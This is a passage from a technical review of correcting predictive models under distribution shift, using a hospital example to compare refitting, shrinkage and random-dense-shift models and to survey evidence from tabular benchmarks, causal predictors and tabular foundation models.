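They then learned a separate correction for each kind of change and combined the corrections when several changes occurred at once. To learn these, they could reset the simulator to exactly the same state before and after a change, which gives much cleaner evidence than ordinary labelled cases. Over ten runs of the stacking task, the combined corrections succeeded every time, compared with 33% for the best method that did not combine corrections.

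The corrections did not always combine well. When the robot's commands were altered and also delayed by two steps, simply adding the corrections gave a success rate of 50%, compared with 83% for correcting only the commands. Applying the corrections in the right order brought the rate back to 83%.

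## What happens when the error is spread over the whole system?

Replacing one part of a model works only if the error is in that part. But two hospitals may differ slightly in referral habits, laboratory methods, record-keeping and treatments all at once. Every coefficient is then slightly wrong, with no single error large enough to stand out.

In one example, a linear model has 100 uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and Hospital B has 200 target labels. The inputs are also exactly uncorrelated in the labelled sample (an orthogonal design), so the estimate of each coefficient does not depend on the others and has a variance of 1/200 = 0.005. The source model's excess risk is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients, which is 1 whether four known coefficients have each moved by 0.5 or all 100 have each moved by 0.1.

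| Correction | Excess risk if four coefficients moved by 0.5 | Excess risk if all 100 moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refit the four | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Refit all 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shrink towards the source model | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Refitting four coefficients adds an estimation error of 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. If only those four have moved, that is the only error left. If all 100 have moved, refitting four removes 0.04 of the original error and leaves 0.96, so the hospital gains almost nothing. A full refit removes all of the original error in both cases but adds an estimation error of 100 × 0.005 = 0.50.

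### How an error escapes any single mechanism

The simplest case is many small, separate changes. The hospital has to learn 100 unrelated numbers, each only 1.4 times as large as the standard error of its estimate.

An unmeasured cause can also alter many relations at once. Suppose most patients in hospital B take a drug that hospital A never used and neither hospital records, and the drug lowers all 100 coefficients by 0.1. If hospital B knows that every coefficient fell by the same amount, it has only one number to estimate, and the excess risk falls to 0.005. Ha and Chen analyse this kind of low-dimensional correction. A shift in many coefficients is hard to correct when they move independently or when nobody knows the pattern.

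Sometimes the variables are too coarse to match the mechanisms. Suppose a laboratory reports only the total of two substances, which vary independently and with equal variance among patients. The outcome rises by 1 for each unit of the first substance and does not depend on the second. The best slope for predicting the outcome from the total is then 0.5. If the variance of the second substance triples in hospital B, the slope falls to 0.25. Only the mechanism behind the second substance has changed, and that substance does not affect the outcome, but every relation that involves the total changes.

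Finally, the model's internal features may mix the mechanisms. Suppose a network turns the 100 inputs into 100 features, each the sum of all the inputs with plus or minus signs, divided by 10. With suitable signs, the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. If one input's coefficient changes by 1, every feature's coefficient changes by 0.1. The shift then looks dense to an engineer who sees only the features, even though an engineer who could work with the original inputs would refit only one number.

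### Shrinking towards the source model

Shrinkage lets every coefficient move but makes large moves costly. It minimises

Σ(y − xᵀβ)² + λ Σⱼ(βⱼ − βⱼ,source)²

over the target labels. This is the squared penalty that served as a baseline in Ha and Chen's simulations. In an orthogonal design, it multiplies each estimated change by n/(n + λ). With 200 labels and a penalty λ of 100, the factor is 2/3. A third of each true change remains uncorrected, which leaves (1/3)² × 1 = 0.11, and the estimation error is (2/3)² × 0.50 = 0.22. The total is 0.33.

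The excess risk under shrinkage depends only on the sum of the squared changes, so it is the same for sparse, dense and mixed-up shifts with the same sum. That makes shrinkage a safe choice when the hospital does not know the pattern of the shift. But for a dense shift, shrinkage would need about 4,900 labels to reach the excess risk of 0.02 that is possible with 200 labels and four known changes. That is only slightly fewer than the 5,000 needed for a full refit.

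The best penalty is the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by the total squared change. Here the best penalty is 100, but a rough guess is good enough, since the excess risk is 0.36 with a penalty of 50 and about 0.38 with 200.

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the penalty from the data. In the example, the squared changes estimated from 200 labels add up to 1.5 on average, of which 0.5 is noise. This sum has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the hospital can estimate the total change fairly well even though it cannot tell which coefficients changed. The James–Stein rule, a classical method of this kind, has an excess risk of about 0.34, close to the ideal penalty's 0.33. With only six coefficients, the estimate of the total is much less reliable.

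A hierarchical model does the same with several source hospitals. It assumes that each coefficient varies between hospitals around a common mean, with variance τ². A new hospital's coefficients start at the mean, and its own labels determine how far they move from it. The estimate of τ² improves slowly as source hospitals are added. For a single coefficient measured precisely in K hospitals, its relative standard error is √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% with five hospitals and 32% with 20. If 100 coefficients share the same τ², five hospitals give a relative standard error of 7%.

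Like Bastani's method, shrinkage towards one source model requires only that model's coefficients, not the data it was trained on. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (2026) shows that lacking the source data need not slow learning. In some of the settings it studies, a method with both the source and target datasets improves at a faster rate than one with either dataset alone. Ridge regression, the general name for fitting with a squared penalty, reaches the same faster rate with the target data and a pretrained model.

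### A model of random, dense shift

Shrinkage needs some idea of how far the coefficients have moved. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, propose a probability model for the shift itself. They construct each source population from the target population as follows:

1. Divide all possible cases into m groups that are equally common in the target. A group combines inputs and outcome, such as patients over 80 with high NT-proBNP who went to hospital.
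2. Draw a random positive weight W for each group.
3. Multiply each group's probability by its weight, divided by the average weight.
4. Draw the source cases from the resulting population.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 with new weights produces another source. The new weights may be correlated with the old ones, so California's data can resemble Washington's more than Pennsylvania's. Because the groups include the outcome, both P(X) and P(Y | X) change, and no mechanism stays exactly the same.

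The central result is a central limit theorem for distributions. Take any numerical property φ of a case, such as age, or age multiplied by the outcome. The difference between its source and target averages is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each group, so it is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance

δ² · Var(φ), where δ² = Var(W)/m

for weights with mean 1. The same δ² applies to every property. With 400 groups and Var(W) = 1, δ² is 0.0025, and every average moves by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. If 24% of patients have the outcome, the typical difference in prevalence is about 2 percentage points.

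The average outcome shifts more in rare groups of patients. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that the shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's frequency. With the same δ², if a group makes up 5% of patients and has a risk of 24%, its risk would typically differ by about 10 percentage points between hospitals.

More source cases cannot remove this uncertainty, because they all come from the same reweighted population. Nature has drawn hospital A's weights once, and the next patient from hospital A carries the same ones. Jeong and Rothenhäusler assume that the source samples are so large that only the shift matters. In a later paper, Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, keep both sources of error. An average from N source cases then has a variance of (1/N + δ²) · Var(φ), and the source is worth

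1/(1/N + δ²)

target cases. With δ² = 0.0025, hospital A's 366 patients are worth 191 from hospital B. Ten thousand patients from hospital A would be worth 385, and no number could be worth more than 400.

More source hospitals help, because the average over K sources with independent weights differs from the target with variance δ²/K. But Jeong and Rothenhäusler treat the target as fixed. They also describe a version in which the target has random weights of its own, and the target's deviation then remains even with unlimited sources.

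### Evidence from genes and incomes

Jeong and Rothenhäusler support the model with gene-expression data from 450 donors and 44 tissues. They treated each tissue as a separate population and chose 1,000 random pairs of genes. For each pair, they calculated the average standardised product of the two genes' activity, which measures how strongly the genes vary together. If two tissues have correlated weights, their 1,000 averages should lie along a line when plotted against each other. A straight line explained 71% of the variation for one pair of tissues and 2% for another. The differences from the brain cortex closely followed a normal distribution, as the theorem predicts.

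They then looked for the mixture of other tissues that best matched the brain cortex. The weights were 0.78 for the frontal cortex, 0.17 for the cerebellum, 0.05 for visceral fat and practically zero for fat under the skin. Neither diagnostic plot showed a clear departure from the model.

The normal pattern is better evidence for a dense shift than the weights are, because we would expect one part of the cortex to resemble another under any kind of shift. The analysis also does not involve predicting an outcome, so it cannot show whether the relation between inputs and an outcome shifts in the same random way.

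In their income experiment, Jeong and Rothenhäusler trained a boosted-tree model on US census data to predict the logarithm of people's income. They started with training cases from California and added more and more from Puerto Rico, whose economy is very different. The other states served as targets in turn. They compared equal weights for all cases, individual weights based on how closely each case's inputs resemble the target's, and one weight for each source. They chose the source weights to match the shares of about 500 occupations in the target as closely as possible.

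With Texas as the target, a few cases from Puerto Rico reduced the error under all three schemes. As more were added, the error rose again with equal weights and with individual weights, but stayed low with source weights. With Washington as the target, even a few cases from Puerto Rico increased the error with equal weights and with individual weights, while the source-weight scheme gave them a weight close to zero. The results for other states resembled one of these two.

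This method uses several sources and no target outcomes. Its success in the experiment shows that weighting whole sources can prevent negative transfer, which is useful even if the shift is not random. It would not help hospital B, because hospital A is the only source and its weight would have to be 1.

### What would target labels add?

Combining the variance formula with a target regression gives an estimate. Under random dense shift, the source coefficients are as good as coefficients from 1/(1/N + δ²) target labels. With n target labels as well, and the best weighted average of the two sets of coefficients, the excess risk is about

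σ²d / (n + 1/(1/N + δ²))

The 100-input example fits this formula. With unlimited source data, an excess risk of 1 for the source model corresponds to δ² = 0.01, so the source model is equivalent to 100 target labels. Adding 200 target labels gives an excess risk of 100/300 = 0.33, the same as shrinkage. The ideal penalty of 100 is the number of target labels to which the source model is equivalent.

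For the heart-failure model, the log-loss version is d divided by twice the same total. If δ² were 0.0025, the source model and the 127 labels from hospital B would together be equivalent to 318 such labels, for an excess risk of about 0.009. The source model alone would give 0.016, and the 127 labels alone would give 0.024. Nobody has measured δ² for these two hospitals, so these figures are only illustrative.

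Labels would also let a hospital test the weakest assumption. Without them, it has to estimate δ² from the inputs and trust that the same value applies to the outcome. Jin and Rothenhäusler tried this with US states, using one state's data and another's inputs to estimate the share of people in the second state who earn over $50,000. Their intervals were much more reliable than those of methods that assume covariate shift, but still missed the true share too often in California, New York and Tennessee. The researchers suggest that the outcome may shift more than the inputs there. A few dozen labels could reveal a large discrepancy between the two shifts.

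The closest existing method uses summaries of the target instead of individual labels. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift*, give the example of a retail chain that has detailed sales records from one shop but only averages from its franchises. Their method, SAGE, compares the averages with those of the source and uses the difference to move the source model one step towards the target. The best step size depends on how noisy the summaries are compared with the source:

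γ = (1/N + δ²) / (1/N + δ² + 1/n)

where n is the number of target cases behind the averages. With 366 source patients, 127 target patients and δ² = 0.0025, the step is 0.40. Anyone who assumed that there was no shift would choose 0.26. Under the model, any step up to twice the best size reduces the expected error, so a full step of 1 would do harm here. A popular alternative, which reweights source cases until their averages match the target's exactly, is equivalent to a full step in large samples.

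Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested SAGE on five years of daily sales data for 50 items in ten shops. The differences between shops were roughly normal but larger than chance would produce, as random dense shift predicts. SAGE had a lower error than both the source model and a version of SAGE that ignored the shift. Its error was close to that of an ideal version that chose its step size using the target test data.

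### Mixtures of systematic and random shift

Real shifts may have a few large components on top of many small ones. Jeong and Rothenhäusler left this case open, and Jin and Rothenhäusler take it up. In their model, a hospital may specialise in older patients, which shifts the age distribution systematically, while many smaller differences perturb everything at random. Their estimator corrects the systematic part by reweighting and treats the rest as extra variance, because reweighting the random part would fit noise. They prove that, under purely random shift, their estimator for that case, which weights whole datasets, has variance no larger than that of even perfect input matching.

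The approach was tested on replications of psychology experiments. In one project, 25 laboratories repeated studies of ten hypotheses under the same protocol, so systematic differences between laboratories were unlikely. Methods that assume covariate shift had large errors and intervals that were too narrow. For one hypothesis, treating the shift as random reduced the error by up to 40%. In a second collection, the organisers chose 13 groups of participants to differ from one another. The hybrid method usually had the lowest error there, but the version that treats the shift as purely random did almost as well.

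These experiments estimate an average outcome or a treatment effect, which is easier than correcting a model with many coefficients. They also use no target outcomes. A hospital with labels could apply the same idea to the coefficients by refitting the few that have clearly changed and shrinking the rest.

### Choosing and weighting sources

The formula for a source's worth can also guide data collection. If the shift is random, a source with 10,000 cases and δ² = 0.01 is worth 99 target cases, while one with 200 cases and δ² = 0.001 is worth 167, so the smaller source is better. *Predicting data value before collection* (2025) turns this trade-off into a method for choosing sources before anyone has collected their outcomes.

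*Minimax optimal adaptive structured transfer learning through semi-parametric domain-varying coefficient model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions, letting the coefficients vary smoothly between environments. As the number of cases per source grows, the target error is flat at first, then falls, then levels off. The level it reaches depends on the number of sources and target labels, so more cases from the same sources do not lower it.

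### What can a method guarantee without any structure?

Minimax theory asks for the lowest error that a method can guarantee over every problem of a given kind. For one source whose coefficients differ from the target's by at most h in total (the square root of the summed squared changes), Chakraborty and Maity show that the best guarantee is of the order of

σ²d/(n + N) + min(h², σ²d/n)

With unlimited source data, the first term vanishes. In the 100-input example, the second term is min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. Shrinkage achieves 0.33, which is better only by a constant factor. No method can guarantee much less than 0.33 when there are many coefficients and only the total change is known, by a classical theorem of Pinsker. A lower guarantee therefore requires knowing something about the pattern of the changes.

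For classification, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, measure the difference between environments by a transfer exponent ρ, which satisfies

(target excess risk)^ρ ≤ C · (source excess risk)

for every classifier in the class. If ρ is 1, the two excess risks shrink in proportion. If ρ is 2 and C is 1, a classifier needs a source excess risk of 0.0001 to guarantee 0.01 in the target. This can happen when the right cut-off is at a point where the source has few cases, since an error there costs little in the source but more in the target.

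When the outcomes contain no noise and the same classifier is best in both environments, the best guaranteed rate is, up to constants and logarithms,

min{(d/N)^(1/ρ), d/n}

where d is the VC dimension. With d = 6 and 10,000 source cases, the source is worth about 245 target labels if ρ is 2, and about 70 if ρ is 3. The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer, so hospital A's data can be useful to hospital B when B's data are of little use to A.

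As in linear regression, a method that uses only the more informative dataset can do about as well as one that uses both. Hanneke and Kpotufe's algorithm, which resembles their procedure described earlier, reaches the optimal rate without requiring the user to know ρ or which dataset is more informative.

A dense shift usually breaks the assumption that the same classifier is best in both environments. The source's contribution to the error then cannot fall below the target excess risk of the best source model, as in the linear regression result. This agrees with the limit of 1/δ² in the random shift model.

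Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, assume instead that the inputs have the same distribution everywhere but their relation to the outcome changes, which they call posterior drift. Their classifier takes a vote among the nearest labelled cases, weighting source and target cases differently. It attains the minimax rate, and a version tuned from the data comes within a logarithmic factor of that rate. Nearest-neighbour methods need many cases when there are more than a few inputs, so this classifier is of limited help to a hospital with 50 labels.

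Other results show how much such methods lose by not knowing how the environments relate. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (2023) finds that a learner that must also choose the class of models may do arbitrarily worse than an informed learner. *When More Data Doesn't Help* (2026) proves that for classification with many sources, no method using only the data can always match the best informed rate, even with large samples from every source.

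### How to distinguish a sparse shift from a dense one

A simple check uses only the inputs. For each input, or each product of two inputs, the hospital divides the difference between the source and target averages by its standard error. It then makes a QQ plot of the sorted values against the quantiles of a standard normal distribution. Without a shift, the points follow a line with slope 1. A sparse shift leaves most points on that line but moves a few far from it. A random dense shift produces a steeper line.

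The check needs many properties to compare and many target cases. Suppose δ² is 0.0025 and the source is very large. With 127 target patients, the expected slope is 1.15. With six uncorrelated inputs, chance moves the slope by about 0.29, too much for the shift to be detected. With 100 inputs, chance moves it by 0.07, and the shift would be barely detectable. Ten thousand unlabelled patients would raise the expected slope to 5.1, making the shift easy to detect.

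Jin and Rothenhäusler turn the plot into a test. They estimate δ² from the inputs and flag any input whose average has moved further than random shift would explain. The test needs more than a handful of inputs. If the hospital estimates δ² from the same six inputs, a large change in one of them also raises the estimate, so no input can exceed √6 ≈ 2.45 standard deviations. The cut-off for six inputs is 2.64, so the test would never flag anything. The hospital would have to add further properties, such as products of inputs, or use its own knowledge of what has changed.

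The choice of variables may also make a sparse shift look dense. Zhang and Rothenhäusler convert their data into uncorrelated combinations of variables before drawing the plot. These combinations can spread one large change over many points, as in the network with mixed features. A hospital should therefore also compare the original variables.

The hospital needs labels to learn how the outcome's mechanism has changed, because the inputs alone cannot show this. In the 100-input example, it can test each coefficient for a change, correcting for 100 tests. If a total squared change of 1 is divided equally among s coefficients, detecting each one 80% of the time takes about 19 × s labels, or about 190 for ten changed coefficients, 470 for 25 and 1,900 for 100. Even then, the hospital cannot infer the number of changed mechanisms from the number of changed coefficients.

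### The cost of assuming the wrong kind of shift

The last table gives the approximate excess risk in the 100-input example when the hospital does not know which coefficients have changed. The hospital has 200 labels, and the total squared change is again 1.

| Strategy | 4 moved by 0.5 | 25 moved by 0.2 | 100 moved by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each coefficient and refit those with a significant change | 0.02 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
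| Shrink all of them towards the source | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Refit those with a significant change and shrink the rest | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

If the hospital wrongly assumes a sparse shift, it ends up slightly worse off than if it had left the model alone, because the tests detect only about two of the 100 changes, mostly ones that look larger than they are by chance. Wrongly assuming a dense shift does less harm, because shrinkage still removes two thirds of the excess risk. If the only possibilities are 4 and 100 changed coefficients, testing alone has the lower expected risk only if the hospital is at least 70% sure that the shift is sparse.

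The combined strategy loses little in either case, so the hospital does not have to decide in advance. In the middle column, three quarters of the coefficients are unchanged. Many people would call that a sparse change, but with 200 labels the tests find only about a quarter of the changed coefficients.

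## How do the methods compare on real data?

The right correction depends on what has changed, so it helps to know which changes are common. Most broad comparisons use tabular data, with one row per case and one column per input, such as hospital records, surveys and loan applications. They separate changes in the inputs, P(X), from changes in the relation between inputs and outcome, P(Y | X), but do not count how many mechanisms changed.

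### Splitting a fall in performance into parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a way to divide a rise in loss between these two kinds of change. We can compare a model's loss in two hospitals only for types of patient that both hospitals have. Cai and colleagues therefore define a common population, which gives most weight to inputs that are frequent in both environments:

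C(x) ∝ Pₛ(x) · Pₜ(x) / (Pₛ(x) + Pₜ(x))

The calculation then moves from source to target in three steps, changing one thing at a time. In an earlier example, the share of old patients rose from 30% to 60% and their risk rose from 30% to 50%, but the model still predicted a 30% risk for them. The common population in that example is 44% old.

| Inputs | Outcomes given the inputs | Average squared loss | Change |
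|---|---|---|---|
| Source (30% old) | As in source | 0.126 | |
| Common (44% old) | As in source | 0.143 | +0.017 |
| Common (44% old) | As in target | 0.178 | +0.035 |
| Target (60% old) | As in target | 0.210 | +0.032 |

The changed inputs account for 0.049 of the rise and the changed relation for 0.035 (42%). These shares nearly match the Shapley values for this example. A correction could remove only the excess loss, which is half of the 0.035.

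C(x) can't be calculated directly when there are many inputs, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. If there are equal numbers of each, a case's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the other group.

Each step suggests a different remedy. If the first step accounts for most of the rise, re-weighting the source data may be enough. If the middle step is large, the model needs new labels or additional inputs. If the last step is large, it needs labels from types of patient who are rare in the source data, such as the patients over 90 in an earlier example.

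The method needs a fair number of target labels. In the paper's main example, a model that predicts employment is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. With only 50 Maryland labels, the standard error of the Maryland accuracy would be about 7 points, even before re-weighting.

Averages can also hide a group for whom the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the approach to search for such groups and for the variables behind the change. The user sets in advance the minimum group size and the minimum fall in performance that would matter.

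### Which shifts are common?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition in WhyShift, a benchmark built from US census surveys and records of road accidents and taxi rides. They compared 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. The table shows seven pairs of environments they chose to cover a range of shifts. The last column shows how well a configuration's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target.

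| Task | Source and target | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed P(Y \| X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
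| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers built the last pair by resampling because strong shifts in the inputs alone were hard to find. Among 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, a change in P(Y | X) was the main reason in 80% according to the paper's introduction and 87% according to its analysis. These figures exclude pairs with smaller falls, so they do not show how often P(Y | X) changes in general. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised in 2025), an enlarged version of the study, covers eight datasets and 45 methods and still finds that changes in P(Y | X) are the most common kind of shift.

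Liu and colleagues suspect that missing inputs cause many of these changes. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census survey, the accuracy lost in moving from California to Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same input made no significant difference when the target was South Dakota.

Accuracy losses seem to have a different cause in TableShift, Gardner and colleagues' benchmark of 15 tasks. The best boosted-tree model (a sum of many small decision trees) loses between 1 and 34 points of accuracy, depending on the task. The size of the loss correlates at about 0.7 with the change in how common the outcome is, but has no clear relation to the researchers' measures of change in P(X) or P(Y | X).

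The two findings are compatible. When an outcome becomes more common, P(Y | X) usually changes too, as it does under pure label shift. Accuracy is also very sensitive to prevalence. A model that predicts "no" for everyone is 80% accurate if 20% of people have the outcome and 60% accurate if 40% do. Neither benchmark is a random sample of real shifts, and Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which good models had a statistically significant gap.

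The studies also differ on whether accuracy in the source predicts accuracy in the target. Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 across tasks, but some correlation is expected there because a task that is easy in one environment tends to be easy in the other. A hospital choosing between models for a single target is closer to the situation in WhyShift, where source and target accuracy were only weakly related whenever P(Y | X) had changed a lot.

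In TableShift, no method consistently beat boosted trees. Methods designed for robustness sometimes narrowed the performance gap between source and target, but mostly by doing worse on the source. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues found that distributionally robust methods, which train for the worst case among populations near the source, did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and its settings mattered more than the details of the robust method.

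Target data were more useful. When Liu and colleagues chose each method's settings by its accuracy on target cases, both boosted trees and robust methods improved substantially. They also added 250 labelled cases from Puerto Rico to the Californian training data. This helped more when all 250 came from the group whose relation to income had changed most, mainly university-educated people in fields such as business, law and education. But the algorithm that identified this group also needs labelled target cases, and they had 4,000, so the experiment does not show that a hospital could find the right group with only 250 labels.

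### What do 32 labels add?

The largest test with few labels is in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It uses three census tasks and treats 50 US states and one other territory as environments. Each ordered pair of environments is one shift, which gives 2,550 shifts per task and 7,650 in total.

The researchers turned each person's record into text, such as "The age is 40", and a language model converted the text into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an embedding. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 people from the source. To adapt the network, they continued training it on 32 labelled people from the target and used 32 more to choose settings. They kept the language model fixed throughout.

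The performance measure is the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the two classes. The table shows how often the embedding method outperformed models trained on the original columns, counting only the pairs in which the best method led by more than one point.

| Task | Wins without adaptation | Wins after adaptation on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
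| Income above $50,000 | 85% | 86% |
| Moved home in the past year | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

On the insurance task, adaptation with a few labels raised the score by 1.2 points on average. In the 500 pairs where P(Y | X) had changed most, the gain was 5.4 points, which put the adapted network 2.2 points ahead of boosted trees. The other 2,050 pairs must therefore have gained only about 0.2 points on average.

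Zeng and colleagues compared two uses of 64 labels: choosing settings with all 64, or choosing settings with 32 and adapting the model with the other 32. Adaptation was only marginally better on the income task but clearly better on the other two. Adding background information about each state, from Wikipedia or a language model, sometimes improved results and sometimes made them worse.

Training on 32 labels can improve a network with thousands of weights because it starts from the source weights and uses a low learning rate, which keeps the weights from moving far, much as shrinkage does. Retraining the whole network worked about as well as training only small matrices added to it. A third approach, which adjusted only the description of the state, was several points worse on insurance.

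The comparison with other methods is less informative. The models trained on the original columns used target labels only to choose settings, while the adapted network was also trained on 32 more. None of the listed baselines updates the intercept, which would also change who falls above the 50% threshold and so could raise the F1 score. GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, received 32 target labels in its prompt but none of the large source sample. It did much worse than the adapted network, but this is weak evidence about current language models.

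An average over hundreds of pairs also does not show what a single user would see. With 32 validation labels and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 8 points, so a hospital could not tell from its own labels whether its accuracy had risen or fallen by 1.2 points.

### Do models with only causal inputs transfer better?

If mechanisms are stable, a model that uses only causes of the outcome might lose less accuracy in a new environment. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks, 14 of them from TableShift, without using target labels to train or choose models. It used published research to sort the inputs into groups. For predicting diabetes, the clearly causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A wider "arguably causal" set added inputs such as obesity, which can contribute to diabetes but can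 also result from its treatment. High blood pressure counted as an effect.

In all 16 tasks, models with every input were at least as accurate as the causal models in both source and target, within the margin of error. They also often lost less accuracy between source and target, significantly so in seven tasks. The causal models had a smaller loss in only one task, where they predicted the more common outcome every time. In all five tasks where effects of the outcome could be identified, adding those effects to the causal inputs improved accuracy in the target.

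The narrow causal sets were very small. The one for predicting deaths in intensive care had only five of the 7,491 inputs. In seven tasks, models using these sets did little more than predict the more common outcome, so they had little accuracy to lose. The wider sets are a fairer test. Models using them had a loss of accuracy indistinguishable from that of the full models in 15 tasks, but they were no more accurate than the full models in the target.

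Automatic methods did not make the causal approach work. Five training methods that look for invariant relations were no better than standard models on the arguably causal inputs in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use them. Invariant causal prediction found causes in one of six tasks. They also drew 500 random sets of inputs for each task, and almost none beat the full set. The exceptions were in the task of predicting whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved transfer, even though that skill is plainly a cause of the result.

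In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that these tests do not meet the theory's conditions. They looked at three of the tasks where full models had the largest advantage. Many of the inputs labelled causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task, changed the most in their relation to the outcome, while many other inputs were stable. They conclude that Nastl and Hardt misjudged some causes or that hidden variables affect both the inputs and the outcome.

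This evidence is limited because the plots treat each input separately. For example, the relation between education and income can change because people with a given level of education are now older, even if the mechanism that sets income has not changed.

Machlanski and colleagues also argue that the shifts may have been too mild, and Nastl and Hardt agree that causal inputs need a strong shift to come out ahead. A simulation in the reply makes it possible to calculate how strong. The outcome is

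y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input, r stands for the other inputs, and s is 1 in the source. If x and r are independent with mean 0, and b·r has variance v, then in the target the full model has an excess risk of (1 − s)²v and the model with x alone has s²v. Dropping r helps only if s falls below 1/2, so the relation has to lose more than half its strength. The simulation used s = −1, a complete reversal. It also puts r directly into the equation for y, so it really compares a stable input with an unstable one, whatever their causal roles.

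The reply is a better defence of the theory than of the practice, because a hospital would also have to rely on published research to decide which inputs are causes, and would often make the same mistakes. The hospital needs target labels to find out which relations have changed. Until it has them, the full source model is the better default on data like these. Kostin and colleagues' procedure is consistent with this result, since its candidates always include the full model. Nastl and Hardt name two problems where earlier research suggests causal methods may help: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change of record system.

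### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models are trained on a very large number of datasets, usually artificial ones. A trained model takes a table of labelled cases as context and predicts new cases in one pass, without changing its weights. This seems well suited to small samples, because a hospital could simply put its labelled patients into the context.

So far, the broad tests have mostly used source cases as context. Zeng and colleagues did this with TabPFN, an early model from 2022, and it did much worse than their adapted network. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on three TableShift tasks. They report that AUC was 0.003 to 0.060 lower in the target than in the source, although one of their plots also includes a few slight improvements. Models that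 ranked people better in the source tended to do so in the target too. Pretraining on real tables gave higher scores overall but did not reduce the drop in AUC.

The pattern for AUC differs from the pattern for accuracy. On the home loan repayment task, the boosted trees in TableShift lost 23 points of accuracy, but the foundation models' AUC fell only moderately. On the task of predicting lead in children's blood, accuracy fell by just 5 points, but the falls in AUC were the largest of any task. The loan task has a large change in how common the outcome is, which harms yes-or-no predictions much more than ranking. An intercept update might therefore repair much of the damage on the loan task, but it would not restore the lost ranking on the lead task. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models.

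*Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Some datasets were split by group, such as hospital or country, so that no group appeared in both the training and test data. The foundation models did best on small datasets with ordinary random splits. After adjusting for other properties of the data, only two were significantly associated with a worse rank: more than 100,000 training cases and splits by group. The set-up may partly explain the weakness on new groups, because one foundation model improved substantially when the researchers turned off their special processing of grouped data. Several of the researchers helped to develop the foundation models, so they had little reason to exaggerate this weakness. The benchmark excludes datasets with fewer than 100 training cases.

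An obvious way to use target labels with these models is to add the labelled target cases to the source cases in the context, but this can cause negative transfer, according to *Context-Constrained Transfer Learning for Tabular Foundation Models via Data Distillation* (2026). Suppose patients of a certain type have a risk of 20% in the source and 35% in the target, and the context contains 5,000 source patients and 50 target patients of this type. A model that treats them all alike would predict about 20.1%. The paper proposes selecting a small, informative set of source cases to accompany the target cases, which also keeps the table within the model's size limit.

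*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) includes shifts in the artificial training data, which it generates from structural causal models in which a few causal links change over time. The model receives the date of each case and extrapolates the changes into later periods without target labels. On 18 datasets, eight of them artificial, it averaged 74.4% accuracy on later periods, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. This result gives some support to the assumption that shifts are sparse, but the model needs source data from several periods, and hospital B has a single source.

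Some shifts may need no special treatment. *TabPFN* (2025) reports that a standard foundation model sometimes outperforms methods designed for covariate shift. But neither Loza and colleagues nor *Beyond IID* put target labels into the context alongside source cases, so their results show how well source examples transfer, not how well 50 labels correct a model.

### What the benchmarks leave out

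Zeng and colleagues chose their 32 validation cases so that 16 had the outcome and 16 did not. A hospital cannot balance its sample this way without first knowing the outcomes. If 20% of its patients have the outcome, it would have to check about 80 patients to find 16 who do.

Real labels can also be a biased sample. Suppose 20% of a hospital's patients have the outcome, but the hospital learns the outcome only for patients who return. If 90% of patients with the outcome return and only 45% of the others do, 33% of the labelled patients will have the outcome. An intercept update based on these labels would raise every patient's log-odds by 0.69 too much, and collecting more labels the same way would not help.

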